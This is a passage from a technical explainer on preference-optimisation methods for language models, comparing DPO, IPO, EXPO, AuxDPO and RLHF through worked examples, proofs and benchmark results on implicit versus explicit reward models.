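$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

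This average is zero at the start of training and becomes negative once the policy differs from the reference. In the experiments, the policy's answers improved at first as the average fell, then got worse when it fell too far. A drop in the preferred answers' probability therefore does not by itself show that training has gone wrong.

### When one answer always wins

Another problem arises when the comparisons are unanimous. If a share $p$ of people prefer the first answer, the derivation in the previous section gives the best policy's odds as

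$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With a strong penalty (β = 5) and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the best policy makes the first answer 1.6 times as likely as the second if 90% of people prefer it. If 99% prefer it, the ratio is 2.5. If everyone prefers it, the ratio is infinite, whatever the value of β.

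Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) made this objection to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The problem can appear even when people disagree, because training uses only the recorded choices. If 80% of people prefer one answer to another, there is a 51% chance that three people picked at random will all choose it. With one label per pair, as in many datasets, every recorded comparison is unanimous.

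In principle, the reward model in RLHF fits the same infinite gap. In practice, developers regularise the reward model so that its scores stay finite, and the KL penalty in the second stage can then limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model that developers could regularise or stop training early.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the log odds of winning with the plain probability of winning. An answer's reward becomes its Borda count, which can't exceed 1. With two equally common answers, the one that always wins has a Borda count of 0.75, since it ties with itself half the time, and the loser has 0.25. The difference is 0.5, and dividing by β gives the target in the IPO loss:

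$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

IPO's target gap is 5 at β = 0.1 and 0.5 at β = 1. A gap beyond the target raises the loss, so training reduces it. In the two-answer example, where the reference model gives both answers equal probability, DPO's best policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 1 at every β. IPO's best policy gives it 0.993 at β = 0.1, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.52 at β = 5.

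The original evidence for IPO came from toy problems with two to four possible answers, but later work supports the theoretical point. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, confirm that with one label per pair, the policies that minimise the DPO loss do not depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β, while those that minimise the IPO loss do. Real DPO models still resemble their reference models, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the limits developers place on training, such as stopping early. The reward gaps in a real DPO model therefore depend partly on when its developers stopped training.

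IPO limits the gap, but it doesn't stop displacement. With β at 0.217, its target gap is the 2.3 from the opening example, so its loss would be zero with probabilities of 0.05 for the preferred answer and 0.005 for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement in their one-word experiments when they used IPO instead of DPO.

### Answers that nobody compared

The DPO loss depends only on answers in the dataset. If a policy begins to favour an unusual answer, RLHF will sample that answer often and penalise it each time, while offline DPO never samples it.

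*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three answers. Labellers prefer the first to the second, and the reference model never gives the third. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, because it makes the first answer infinitely more likely than the second. PPO would not produce this policy, since the KL penalty for giving the third answer is infinite. The example breaks the 2023 theorem's assumption that the reference model gives every answer some probability, but the same problem arises when that probability is small instead of zero. If the reference model gave the third answer with probability 0.001 and the policy gave it with probability 0.9, RLHF would subtract 6.8β from the reward each time the policy gave that answer, while the DPO loss would still include no penalty for it.

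IPO has the same gap. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that when labellers compare only two of three answers, IPO fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two, but the third can have almost any probability. The trained model's divergence from the reference model can then be unbounded.

These constructions show what the losses permit, but not what training will do. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, note that it is unclear whether DPO would ever produce the policy in one such counterexample. But they also show that comparing every answer doesn't fully solve the problem. If the policy can't express the true reward, even the policy with the lowest loss may give the best answer less probability than the reference model did.

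### Whether the policy ranks the pair correctly

Since DPO widens the gap between two answers, we might expect the trained model to give the preferred one a higher probability. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often this happens, which they call ranking accuracy. It compares the policy's probabilities directly, whereas the accuracy of the implicit reward first divides them by the reference model's.

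The implicit reward and the policy's probabilities can rank the same two answers differently. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.10, and training moves them to 0.03 and 0.06. The implicit reward now ranks the pair correctly, because training made the preferred answer three times as likely and the rejected one less likely. But the policy is still twice as likely to give the rejected answer.

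Chen and colleagues found ranking accuracies below 60% on most common preference datasets for well-known open models of the time, some trained with DPO and others with RLHF. They used the formula for the best policy's odds to calculate the ideal accuracy, which is what perfect training would achieve. This can be below 100%. If the reference odds are 1 to 10 against the preferred answer and 73% of people prefer it, the best policy still ranks the pair wrongly at β = 1, though not at β = 0.1. But for most of the models they tested, the ideal accuracy at the median β was above 90%, and actual accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points below the ideal.

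"Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings" reports that DPO rarely corrects the order when the reference model ranks two answers wrongly, and proves that even mild errors can be extremely hard to correct. The loss helps explain why. Suppose the reference model's log probability for the preferred answer is 30 lower than for the rejected one, as can easily happen with long answers. At β = 0.1, the log-ratio gap must exceed 30 to reverse the order, and by then the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.05. Training could reach a fairly low loss and stop well before that.

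Low ranking accuracy doesn't prove that a model is poor. Preferred answers tend to be longer, and longer answers usually have a lower probability because they have more tokens. Adjusting for length raised the accuracy of a DPO model called Zephyr from 42% to 54%, still far below its ideal accuracy. Chen and colleagues don't recommend using ranking accuracy to judge quality, and they found that its relation to quality changes during training. While the model is close to the reference model, ranking accuracy and the rate at which judges prefer the model's answers rise together. Once the model has moved too far away, one tends to rise as the other falls.

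### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In RLHF, training too hard against a reward model eventually makes answers worse even as their scores improve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this by using one reward model in place of human judges and training a second on its labels. When a policy was optimised against the second model, the policy's score under the first could fall.

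DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose to a peak and then fell. With a weak KL penalty, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

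The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO stayed closer to the reference model and was less prone to over-optimisation, showing little or none with the largest model. These results provide some of the language-model evidence that the original IPO paper lacked, although they come mainly from one summarisation task.

The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RLHF also described these results. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, it has the form

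$$R(d) = d\,(a - c \log d)$$

where $a$ and $c$ are constants fitted to the data. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the match doesn't establish a common cause. In RLHF, the policy finds unfamiliar answers that the reward model scores too highly. DPO never scores new answers during training, and Rafailov and colleagues instead blame the many answers its loss leaves unconstrained.

One symptom of over-optimisation was that the implicit reward tracked the length of a model's own summaries. It did so more closely in weaker models and under tighter KL penalties, perhaps because a model with little room to change relies on the simplest feature available. But a version of DPO that corrected for length still over-optimised.

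After controlling for model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy predicted which policies would write better summaries. A developer choosing a model to deploy therefore has to test the models' answers directly, as the Olmo 3 team did.

### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, no loss in the family that includes DPO and IPO can improve a policy on prompts where the reference model is poor without also changing it on prompts where the reference is already ideal. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, and the reference model already gives A a probability of 0.73 and B 0.27. With β at 1, DPO's best policy multiplies the reference's odds for A by the preference odds, about 2.7, which raises A's probability to 0.88.

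RLHF with the true reward would produce the same change from 0.73 to 0.88, so the change comes from the objective that RLHF and DPO share. It is a fault if the model should reproduce the split in people's choices, but not if the model should usually give the more popular answer.

Their alternative, EXPO, avoids some of DPO's problems but drops the implicit reward that DPO was supposed to recover. One version takes the policy's probability for the preferred answer as a share of the pair's total, and trains that share towards a weighted average of the reference model's share and the recorded label. In the example it would leave A at 0.73. If the label were unanimous, the reference model gave both answers equal probability and the weights were equal, the share would stop at 0.75. A second version also penalises the policy for rarely giving answers that the reference model often gives, including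 ones that nobody compared. In tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two datasets, GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the datasets' preferred answers, and EXPO's won more often than DPO's or IPO's.

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, keep the implicit reward and add data on how much better one answer is than the other. They argue that we can't tell from a preference pair alone whether a falling probability is a bad sign. If both answers are poor, the model should become less likely to give either.

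ML-RDPO adds a squared penalty for any difference between the implicit reward gap and the gap in ratings. If the ratings differ by 1 and β is 0.1, the penalty is smallest when the log-ratio gap is 10, so the best gap is finite even when everyone prefers the same answer. A related method, RDPO, uses the ratings to shift the DPO loss and doesn't give such pairs a finite best gap. Yet in tests with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, RDPO did best on average, followed by ML-RDPO, and both beat DPO and IPO. The finite target is therefore probably not the main source of the improvement.

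The rating gap also does not resolve the original ambiguity. A pair of answers rated 9 and 8 has the same gap as a pair rated 2 and 1, although we would want the model to give both answers in the first pair more often and both in the second less often.

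## A three-answer example in which the policy cannot express the true reward

DPO recovers the true reward only if the policy can express the best distribution over answers. Gopalan and colleagues show that when the policy can't, DPO may rank the best of three answers last, even with unlimited data from people who all share one reward function.

### DPO as a projection

Every setting of the policy's parameters gives each answer an implicit reward. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of all implicit reward functions the policy can produce this way. For a policy with $d$ parameters, $\mathcal{R}$ is a surface of at most $d$ dimensions in a space with one dimension for every possible prompt-answer pair. Most reward functions in that space are not in $\mathcal{R}$.

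Suppose people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with a true reward $r^*$, and the dataset compares answers $y$ and $y'$ a total of $n_{x,y,y'}$ times. Gopalan and colleagues show that minimising the expected DPO loss gives

$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{r^*}(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big\|\,P_r(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence here compares the real probability of picking $y$ over $y'$ with the probability that $r$ predicts. The proof is that a pair's expected loss equals this divergence plus a term for the randomness of people's choices, and the policy doesn't affect that term.

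DPO therefore projects the true reward onto $\mathcal{R}$, finding the closest reward the policy can express. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, every divergence can be zero and the counts don't matter. If it doesn't, the policy has to get some comparisons wrong, and errors on common pairs add more to the loss than errors on rare ones. The result then depends on which answers the developers compared most often.

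### The three answers

The example has one prompt and one parameter, θ. Answers 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so answer 2 is best. The policy gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third and the expected reward is 1.

The implicit reward is (βθ, −βθ, 0), up to a constant that all three answers share. Answer 3 is in the middle whatever the value of θ. The true order has answer 1 in the middle, so this policy can't reproduce it.

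Suppose the dataset compares only answers 1 and 3. People prefer answer 1 73% of the time, and DPO matches this rate exactly by setting βθ to 1. The implicit reward is then (1, −1, 0), which ranks answer 2 last, although it is the best answer and nobody compared it with the others. At β = 10, θ is 0.1 and the policy gives the three answers probabilities of 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, so the expected true reward falls from 1 to about 0.97.

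Now suppose the dataset compares all three pairs equally often. The loss is lowest at βθ = −0.43, which gives an implicit reward of about (−0.43, 0.43, 0). The best answer ranks first, and at β = 10 the expected reward rises to about 1.01.

| Comparison | True preference | Predicted after comparing only 1 and 3 | Predicted after equal comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 2 over answer 1 | 73% | 12% | 70% |
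| Answer 1 over answer 3 | 73% | 73% | 40% |
| Answer 2 over answer 3 | 88% | 27% | 60% |

Both calculations use the exact preference shares that unlimited data would give, so sampling error does not cause the failure. Even with equal counts, the model wrongly predicts that most people prefer answer 3 to answer 1, and more labels in the same proportions would not correct this.

If the two pairs containing answer 2 are equally common in the dataset, answer 2 drops to last place once comparisons of 1 with 3 are about 3.6 times as common as either. Gopalan and colleagues tried 50 comparisons of 1 with 3 and five of each of the other two pairs, at β = 1. DPO lowered the expected reward to 0.895. IPO and the *Smaug* method, two of the repairs from the previous section, each lowered it to 0.97.

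This mixed dataset is a fairer test than the one that compares only answers 1 and 3, because no method could learn answer 2's reward from data that leaves it out. If the data includes all three pairs, a reward model that can score each answer freely would recover the true gaps exactly.

### Why RLHF avoids the failure

RLHF's reward model learns rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the counts have no effect after that. In the second stage, raising θ slightly from zero would move probability from answer 2 to answer 1 and lower the expected reward, so RLHF lowers θ.

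To work out how far it moves in general, Gopalan and colleagues approximate the expected reward near the starting point by a straight line and the KL penalty by a quadratic. The best parameters are then

$$\theta^* \approx \theta_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}F^{-1}g$$

where $g$ is the slope of the expected reward at the start and $F$, the Fisher information, measures how quickly the KL divergence grows as the parameters change. (If $F$ has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse takes its place.) In the example $g$ is −1/3 and $F$ is 2/3, so θ is −0.5/β. At β = 10 that is −0.05, and the expected reward rises to about 1.02.

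The approximation is accurate only when β is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point. But for any β, RLHF can't lower the expected reward if the reward model is accurate and optimisation succeeds. The starting policy has a KL penalty of zero, so any policy that scores higher on the RLHF objective must also have a higher expected reward.

However, RLHF needs a reward model that can express the true reward. Suppose the reward model had the policy's limitation and could only output rewards of the form (a, −a, 0). From the dataset with 50 comparisons of answers 1 and 3, it would learn (0.40, −0.40, 0), and the second stage would produce the same policy as DPO.

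### AuxDPO

At large β, the policy that RLHF finds has an implicit reward of (−0.5, 0.5, 0). The true reward is this plus (1.5, 1.5, 0). Adding the same amount to answers 1 and 2 doesn't change RLHF's choice of θ in the local approximation, because a small change in θ only shifts probability from one of those answers to the other. Many rewards therefore lead to the same policy, and DPO fails because it can express only one of them.

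Gopalan and colleagues' alternative, AuxDPO, gives each answer in the dataset an extra adjustable number, δ, and fits the comparisons with the sum of the implicit reward and δ:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) + \delta_w - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \delta_l\big)$$

A penalty applies to offsets that would change $g$, the slope that sets RLHF's direction. Offsets of (1.5, 1.5, 0) incur no penalty, while (1, −1, 0) would incur a large one. AuxDPO can then fit all three comparisons exactly with βθ = −0.5, however often each pair appears.

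In the test at β = 1, AuxDPO raised the expected reward to 1.20, whereas DPO had lowered it to 0.895. The best RLHF policy for this β has θ near −1.0 and an expected reward of about 1.42. AuxDPO fell well short of that because it uses a large-β approximation, and β is small here.

AuxDPO improves the policy in this example but doesn't correct its implicit reward. Gopalan and colleagues write that AuxDPO keeps the correct ordering, but the trained policy gives answer 3 a probability of 0.30 and answer 1 only 0.19. The missing information is in the offsets, which exist only for answers in the training data and so can't help score a new answer.

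AuxDPO produced large gains on language models. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the UltraFeedback preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, about 12,000 exam-style questions with ten options each. Accuracy was 25.4% before preference training, 27.1% after DPO, 32.6% after the *Smaug* method and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, AuxDPO's lead over DPO was smaller, 52.0% to 46.6%.

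They also measured how often each policy gave the better answer in RewardBench 2 a higher probability than a worse one. Training Qwen3 0.6B on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered its accuracy by 8% relative to the starting model, while training it with AuxDPO raised accuracy by 18%. But AuxDPO needs more memory. With the 8-billion-parameter model, memory use on most of the eight processors rose from about 29 to 82 gibibytes.

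### When RLHF wins and when DPO does

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods more generally. It assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and evaluates each policy by the RLHF objective under the true reward.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the best distribution? | Outcome |
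|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well as DPO |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| No | No | Either can win, but they tie if both models can express the same rewards |

Their example of RLHF outperforming DPO can use the same one-parameter policy with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. With equal comparisons, DPO leaves the policy at its starting point for every β, because the two good answers push θ equally in opposite directions. RLHF at β = 0.1 gives nearly all the probability to one of the good answers, which raises the expected reward from 0.67 to almost 1. The local approximation does not predict this gain because the slope at the start is zero. For an example in which DPO wins, Shi and colleagues restrict the reward model instead and let the policy be any distribution. The reward model then learns equal scores for all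 three answers, so RLHF leaves the policy unchanged.

Online DPO collects comparisons from the current policy during training. Shi and colleagues prove that this can fail to close the gap when only the policy is limited, even with a sampling method designed to close it. But online DPO can beat both offline DPO and RLHF when neither the policy nor the reward model can express what it needs to and both have the same limits.

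They checked these predictions by comparing RLHF with online DPO on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with a perfect reward model and a weakened policy, while online DPO did better with a weakened reward model and a full policy. These results support the mechanism, but the models were small and deliberately weakened, so we can't infer which case a large modern model falls into.

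### Rewards may be easier to learn than policies

InstructGPT's developers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a policy with 175 billion parameters. The reward model may not be the weak point despite its smaller size, because judging an answer can be easier than writing one. In a maze, for example, a reward model has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction.

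Something similar happens with tokens. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 2 if it ends correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The reference model ends correctly 90% of the time after one opening word and 10% of the time after another. A reward model only has to check the ending. With β at 1, however, the best policy must treat the openings as if they were worth 1.91 and 0.49, values that depend on how the reference model tends to continue.

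Shi and colleagues extend this to limited data. In an artificial two-token task, the reward depends on only $k$ out of $d$ features. A reward model that searches for a few relevant features has an error of order $k \log d / n$ after $n$ comparisons, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$ once $n$ is large. With ten relevant features out of a thousand, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000, ignoring constants. But this search becomes impractical with many features, and their guarantee for a faster method is too weak to prove an advantage at the sample sizes where the lower bound on DPO's error applies.

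Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, found a gap even when the reward model and policy have the same architecture. They proved that RLHF and DPO give the same policy if the reward model and policy can express the same rewards and the policy can express the best fit. They also tested Pythia models on summarising Reddit posts, starting the reward model and policy from the same model and training both on the same comparisons. In the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post and was trained with DPO on the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest.

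GPT-4o preferred the results of online training to those of offline DPO. Online training even improved a policy that had already been through DPO on the same human comparisons. This needs explaining, because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it came from. Swamy and colleagues found that nearly tripling the number of online training examples barely helped, which suggests that the extra samples don't simply make optimisation easier. They favour the explanation that the reward is simpler than the policy and so takes fewer comparisons to learn. Their finding that reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at picking the best of several summaries supports this.

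Their evidence comes mostly from one task, and they present the explanation as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. If the explanation is right, learning the true reward through a policy that can express it may still take more comparisons than developers have.

### Coverage and EXPO

In the previous section, DPO went wrong because the loss left some answers unconstrained. *The Importance of Online Data* deals with that problem through a condition called global coverage. It requires a constant $C$ such that

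$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every prompt, every answer and every policy that training could produce. The reference model must therefore give a reasonable probability to anything the trained policy might favour. The paper argues that DPO needs this condition to be sure of reaching the best policy.

The three-answer example meets the coverage condition with $C$ = 3, since the reference probabilities are all one third, and DPO still fails. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that coverage isn't sufficient. Coverage prevents failures that occur when the policy has too much freedom, but here the policy has too little. Swamy and colleagues also doubt that coverage explains the whole advantage of online training, because they found a gap between online and offline runs even when both used the same method to stay close to the reference model.

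EXPO, Hu and colleagues' method that drops the implicit reward, addresses another fault in DPO. Lowering β eventually makes the ideal policy give only the highest-reward answer. Hu and colleagues want a setting that instead moves the policy smoothly between the reference model and one that reproduces the variety in people's preferences.

The policy's limits remain even without the implicit reward. Suppose we train the one-parameter policy with the first version of EXPO on comparisons of answers 1 and 3, giving equal weight to the reference model and the labels. The target is for answer 1 to have 62% of the pair's probability, which requires θ = 0.47. That lowers answer 2's probability to 0.19 and the expected reward to 0.88.

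### From one parameter to billions

No language model can express every reward function over all possible answers, so in that broad sense DPO is always misspecified. But the failure in the example occurs only when the compared pairs pull the same parameters in different directions and the model cannot satisfy them all.

The policy in the example has one parameter to fit three pairs, but large models have far more parameters than training answers. UltraFeedback has about 340,000 pairs, so at most 680,000 answers, while Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters. A model of that size can probably match almost any set of rewards on the training answers. If it does, the projection has no error on those pairs, and their frequencies don't affect the fit. The projection result doesn't cover answers outside the training data.

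The example is more relevant when developers train only a small part of a model. Low-rank adaptation, a common method, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, which may be fewer than the answers in a large dataset. Stopping training early could have a similar effect, because a model can't fit every pair in a few steps, and the most common kinds of pair contribute most to those steps.

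The parameter count also makes it harder to explain AuxDPO's gains. When a model has far more parameters than there are training answers, probably only all-zero offsets leave RLHF's direction exactly unchanged. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues apply the constraint loosely, one batch at a time, and add a term that stops the offsets from shrinking to zero. The gains may therefore come partly from something else, such as the offsets absorbing mislabelled or unusual pairs.

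Gopalan and colleagues varied the number of trainable parameters. AuxDPO did much better than DPO when they trained only the last block or a small adapter in it, as the theory suggests, but it also did better when they trained every parameter. They didn't vary how often each kind of pair appeared in the language-model data, though that would have been the most direct test of whether the three-answer failure occurs in practice.

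## Implicit and explicit reward models tested on unseen answers

How well the implicit reward ranks answers outside the training data depends on how the network generalises. The natural comparison is with an explicit reward model trained from the same language model on the same pairs with the same loss. If one is more accurate on new pairs, the difference should come mainly from how each computes its score.

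### Familiar and shifted data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made the first systematic comparison. They started from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, and used three preference datasets for training. These were Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and conversations from the public website Chatbot Arena, both labelled by people, and UltraFeedback, labelled by GPT-4. For each combination of model and dataset, they trained both implicit and explicit reward models with three random seeds, then tested them on unseen pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. They tuned the training settings of both kinds on held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

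On unseen pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons, about what a coin toss would give. On the other datasets it was more accurate in over 90%. Across the shifted tests, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most. Averaging over the nine combinations of model and training set gives these figures:

| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
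|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as training | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| Five other datasets | 66.3% | 63.5% |

The explicit reward models consistently scored higher than the implicit ones, but not by much. They scored about 10 points lower on other datasets, a drop several times larger than the gap between the two kinds of reward. That gap averaged 3.7 points for Gemma 2B, 1.4 for Gemma 7B and 3.2 for Mistral 7B, so these results don't show that it disappears as models get larger.

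Because the datasets differ in several ways at once, Lin and colleagues also used Gemma 2B to test shifts in prompts and answers separately. For the prompt shift, they trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested on comparisons of news summaries judged by the same labellers. For the answer shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but used new answers from two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained with several rounds of DPO. GPT-4 judged the new answers by the same procedure used for the original labels. The explicit model did better under both shifts.

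When a reward model supervises training, the answers it scores are hard to keep from shifting, because the policy changes as it learns. Lin and colleagues found that the explicit reward model also produced better policies over repeated rounds of DPO.

The implicit reward did score higher on some tests. After training on Chatbot Arena, Gemma 2B correctly ranked 68.8% of answer pairs from Nectar, another chat dataset, with the implicit reward and 67.8% with the explicit one. With Anthropic's training data instead, the figures were 64.0% and 68.9%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward's accuracy falls most when both the prompts and the answers are very different from those in training.

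### Released DPO models as judges

Most people who use an implicit reward will take it from a DPO model released by someone else. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 80 reward models, including many such DPO models. Its main benchmark has 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. The overall score also gives half weight to older test sets, most of which record people's choices.

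The highest-scoring DPO model, StableLM 2 12B, scored 77.4. Seven open models trained specifically to judge answers did better, and the best of them, ArmoRM, scored 89.0 with only 8 billion parameters. The difference was largest on the older test sets. StableLM scored 48.4% there and the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 scored 52.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the seven specialised models scored between 71% and 75%. Some reward models had an advantage because they had trained on other pairs from those datasets, but the Starling models had not, and the larger one still scored 71.4%.

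These models differ in their training data as well as in how they compute a reward, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about the implicit reward itself than Lin and colleagues' matched comparison, though it does cover larger models. Tülu 2's overall score rose from 71.7 at 7 billion parameters to 76.1 at 70 billion. Qwen 1.5's chat models showed no such trend, scoring 68.7 at 7 billion, 69.8 at 14 billion and 68.2 at 72 billion.

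DPO models could also do very well on particular kinds of question. In one set of difficult pairs, the rejected answer responds to a slightly different question from the one in the prompt. Qwen 1.5 14B, a DPO model, chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 68% for ArmoRM and 31% for the larger Starling model. But a DPO-trained version of Gemma scored only 44%, and Lambert and colleagues found that DPO models' results generally varied more.

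An implicit reward also needs the right reference model. When Lambert and colleagues scored answers by the policy's probability alone, the average accuracy of 14 DPO models fell by 4.5 to 18 points. Using a similar but incorrect reference model reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. Developers don't always say which reference model they used. Qwen's developers didn't, and its chat models scored 25 to 36 points higher on the ordinary chat questions without a reference model. Lambert and colleagues may have guessed the wrong one, in which case the benchmark understates how good Qwen's implicit reward is.

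*RM-Bench* (2024) reports the opposite overall result. It tests nearly 40 reward models on subtle differences in content and on whether an answer's style misleads them, and its DPO models did better than comparable explicit ones. The test was hard for many of the models. Nemotron-340B-Reward, a very large explicit model, was right only 69.5% of the time, and another leading reward model scored 46.6% when the style of the answers was misleading. An implicit reward might have an advantage on such pairs because it adds up a score for every token, so one wrong word can lower the total. But the DPO models also had different training data, which could explain the result just as well.

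The previous section's DPO results on RewardBench 2, a later benchmark from Malik and colleagues, come from comparing the policies' own probabilities without dividing them by the reference model's, so they don't measure the accuracy of the implicit reward.

### How one training step changes the score of another answer

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of the gap that Lin and colleagues had found. They asked how training on one pair of answers changes the reward for an answer outside that pair.

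An explicit reward model first reads the prompt and the whole answer. The network turns them into a hidden representation, a long list of numbers $h_{x,y}$, and the reward is the inner product of this list with a trained vector $u$:

$$r_{\text{EX}}(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$$

To keep the mathematics simple, Razin and colleagues freeze the part of the network that produces the representations, so training changes only $u$. Suppose we take one step of size $\eta$ on a pair where $y_w$ is preferred to $y_l$. The reward of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ then changes by

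$$\Delta r_{\text{EX}}(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\, \langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \rangle$$

Here $g$ is the weight between 0 and 1 from the DPO gradient, calculated from the explicit rewards. The other answer's reward rises if its representation is more closely aligned with that of the preferred answer than with that of the rejected one. The answer's words affect this change only through its representation. Language models tend to give similar representations to texts with similar meanings, so what the reward model learns about one answer can carry over to another that shares none of its words.

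The implicit reward comes from the probability of each token, which the policy calculates before reading that token. Each token's score is the inner product of its vector with the policy's hidden state at that point. If we freeze the hidden states, training can only change the token vectors.

Suppose a labeller prefers "yes" to "no" as a one-word answer. A training step adds a multiple of the hidden state to the vector for "yes" and subtracts the same amount from the vector for "no". The vectors for "sure" and "nope" do not change. The table gives invented numbers, in arbitrary units, for a small step on this pair. For the explicit reward, we assume that the representations measure how strongly a word affirms or denies, with "yes" at 1, "sure" at 0.9, "nope" at −0.9 and "no" at −1.

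| Word | Probability before | Change in token score | Change in implicit reward | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | +1 | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| sure | 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| no | 0.2 | −1 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| nope | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 | −1.8 |

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so each word's log probability changes by its own score change minus the average change. The average change is 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The implicit reward of "sure" therefore falls, even though it means the same as the preferred answer. "Nope" falls by the same amount, so their implicit rewards remain equal. The explicit reward, however, is now higher for "sure" than for "nope".

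With longer answers, the same effect occurs between every token of the new answer and every token of the training answers. To first order, the change is

$$\Delta r_{\text{IM}}(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Big( \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y_w)\,\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}}, h_{x,y_{w,<l}} \rangle - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y_l)\,\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}}, h_{x,y_{l,<l}} \rangle \Big)$$

where $k$ counts the new answer's tokens, the index $l$ counts the training answer's tokens, and each $h$ is the hidden state just before the token in question. The coefficient for a training answer $v$ is

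$$\rho_{k,l}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_l] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x, v_{<l}) - \pi(v_l \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \langle \pi(\cdot \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}),\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, v_{<l}) \rangle$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The next two are the chances that the policy would have written each token in the other's place. The last is large when the policy's likely tokens are similar in both places. In the example, the coefficient of "yes" with itself is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the coefficient of "sure" with "yes" is 0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.4.

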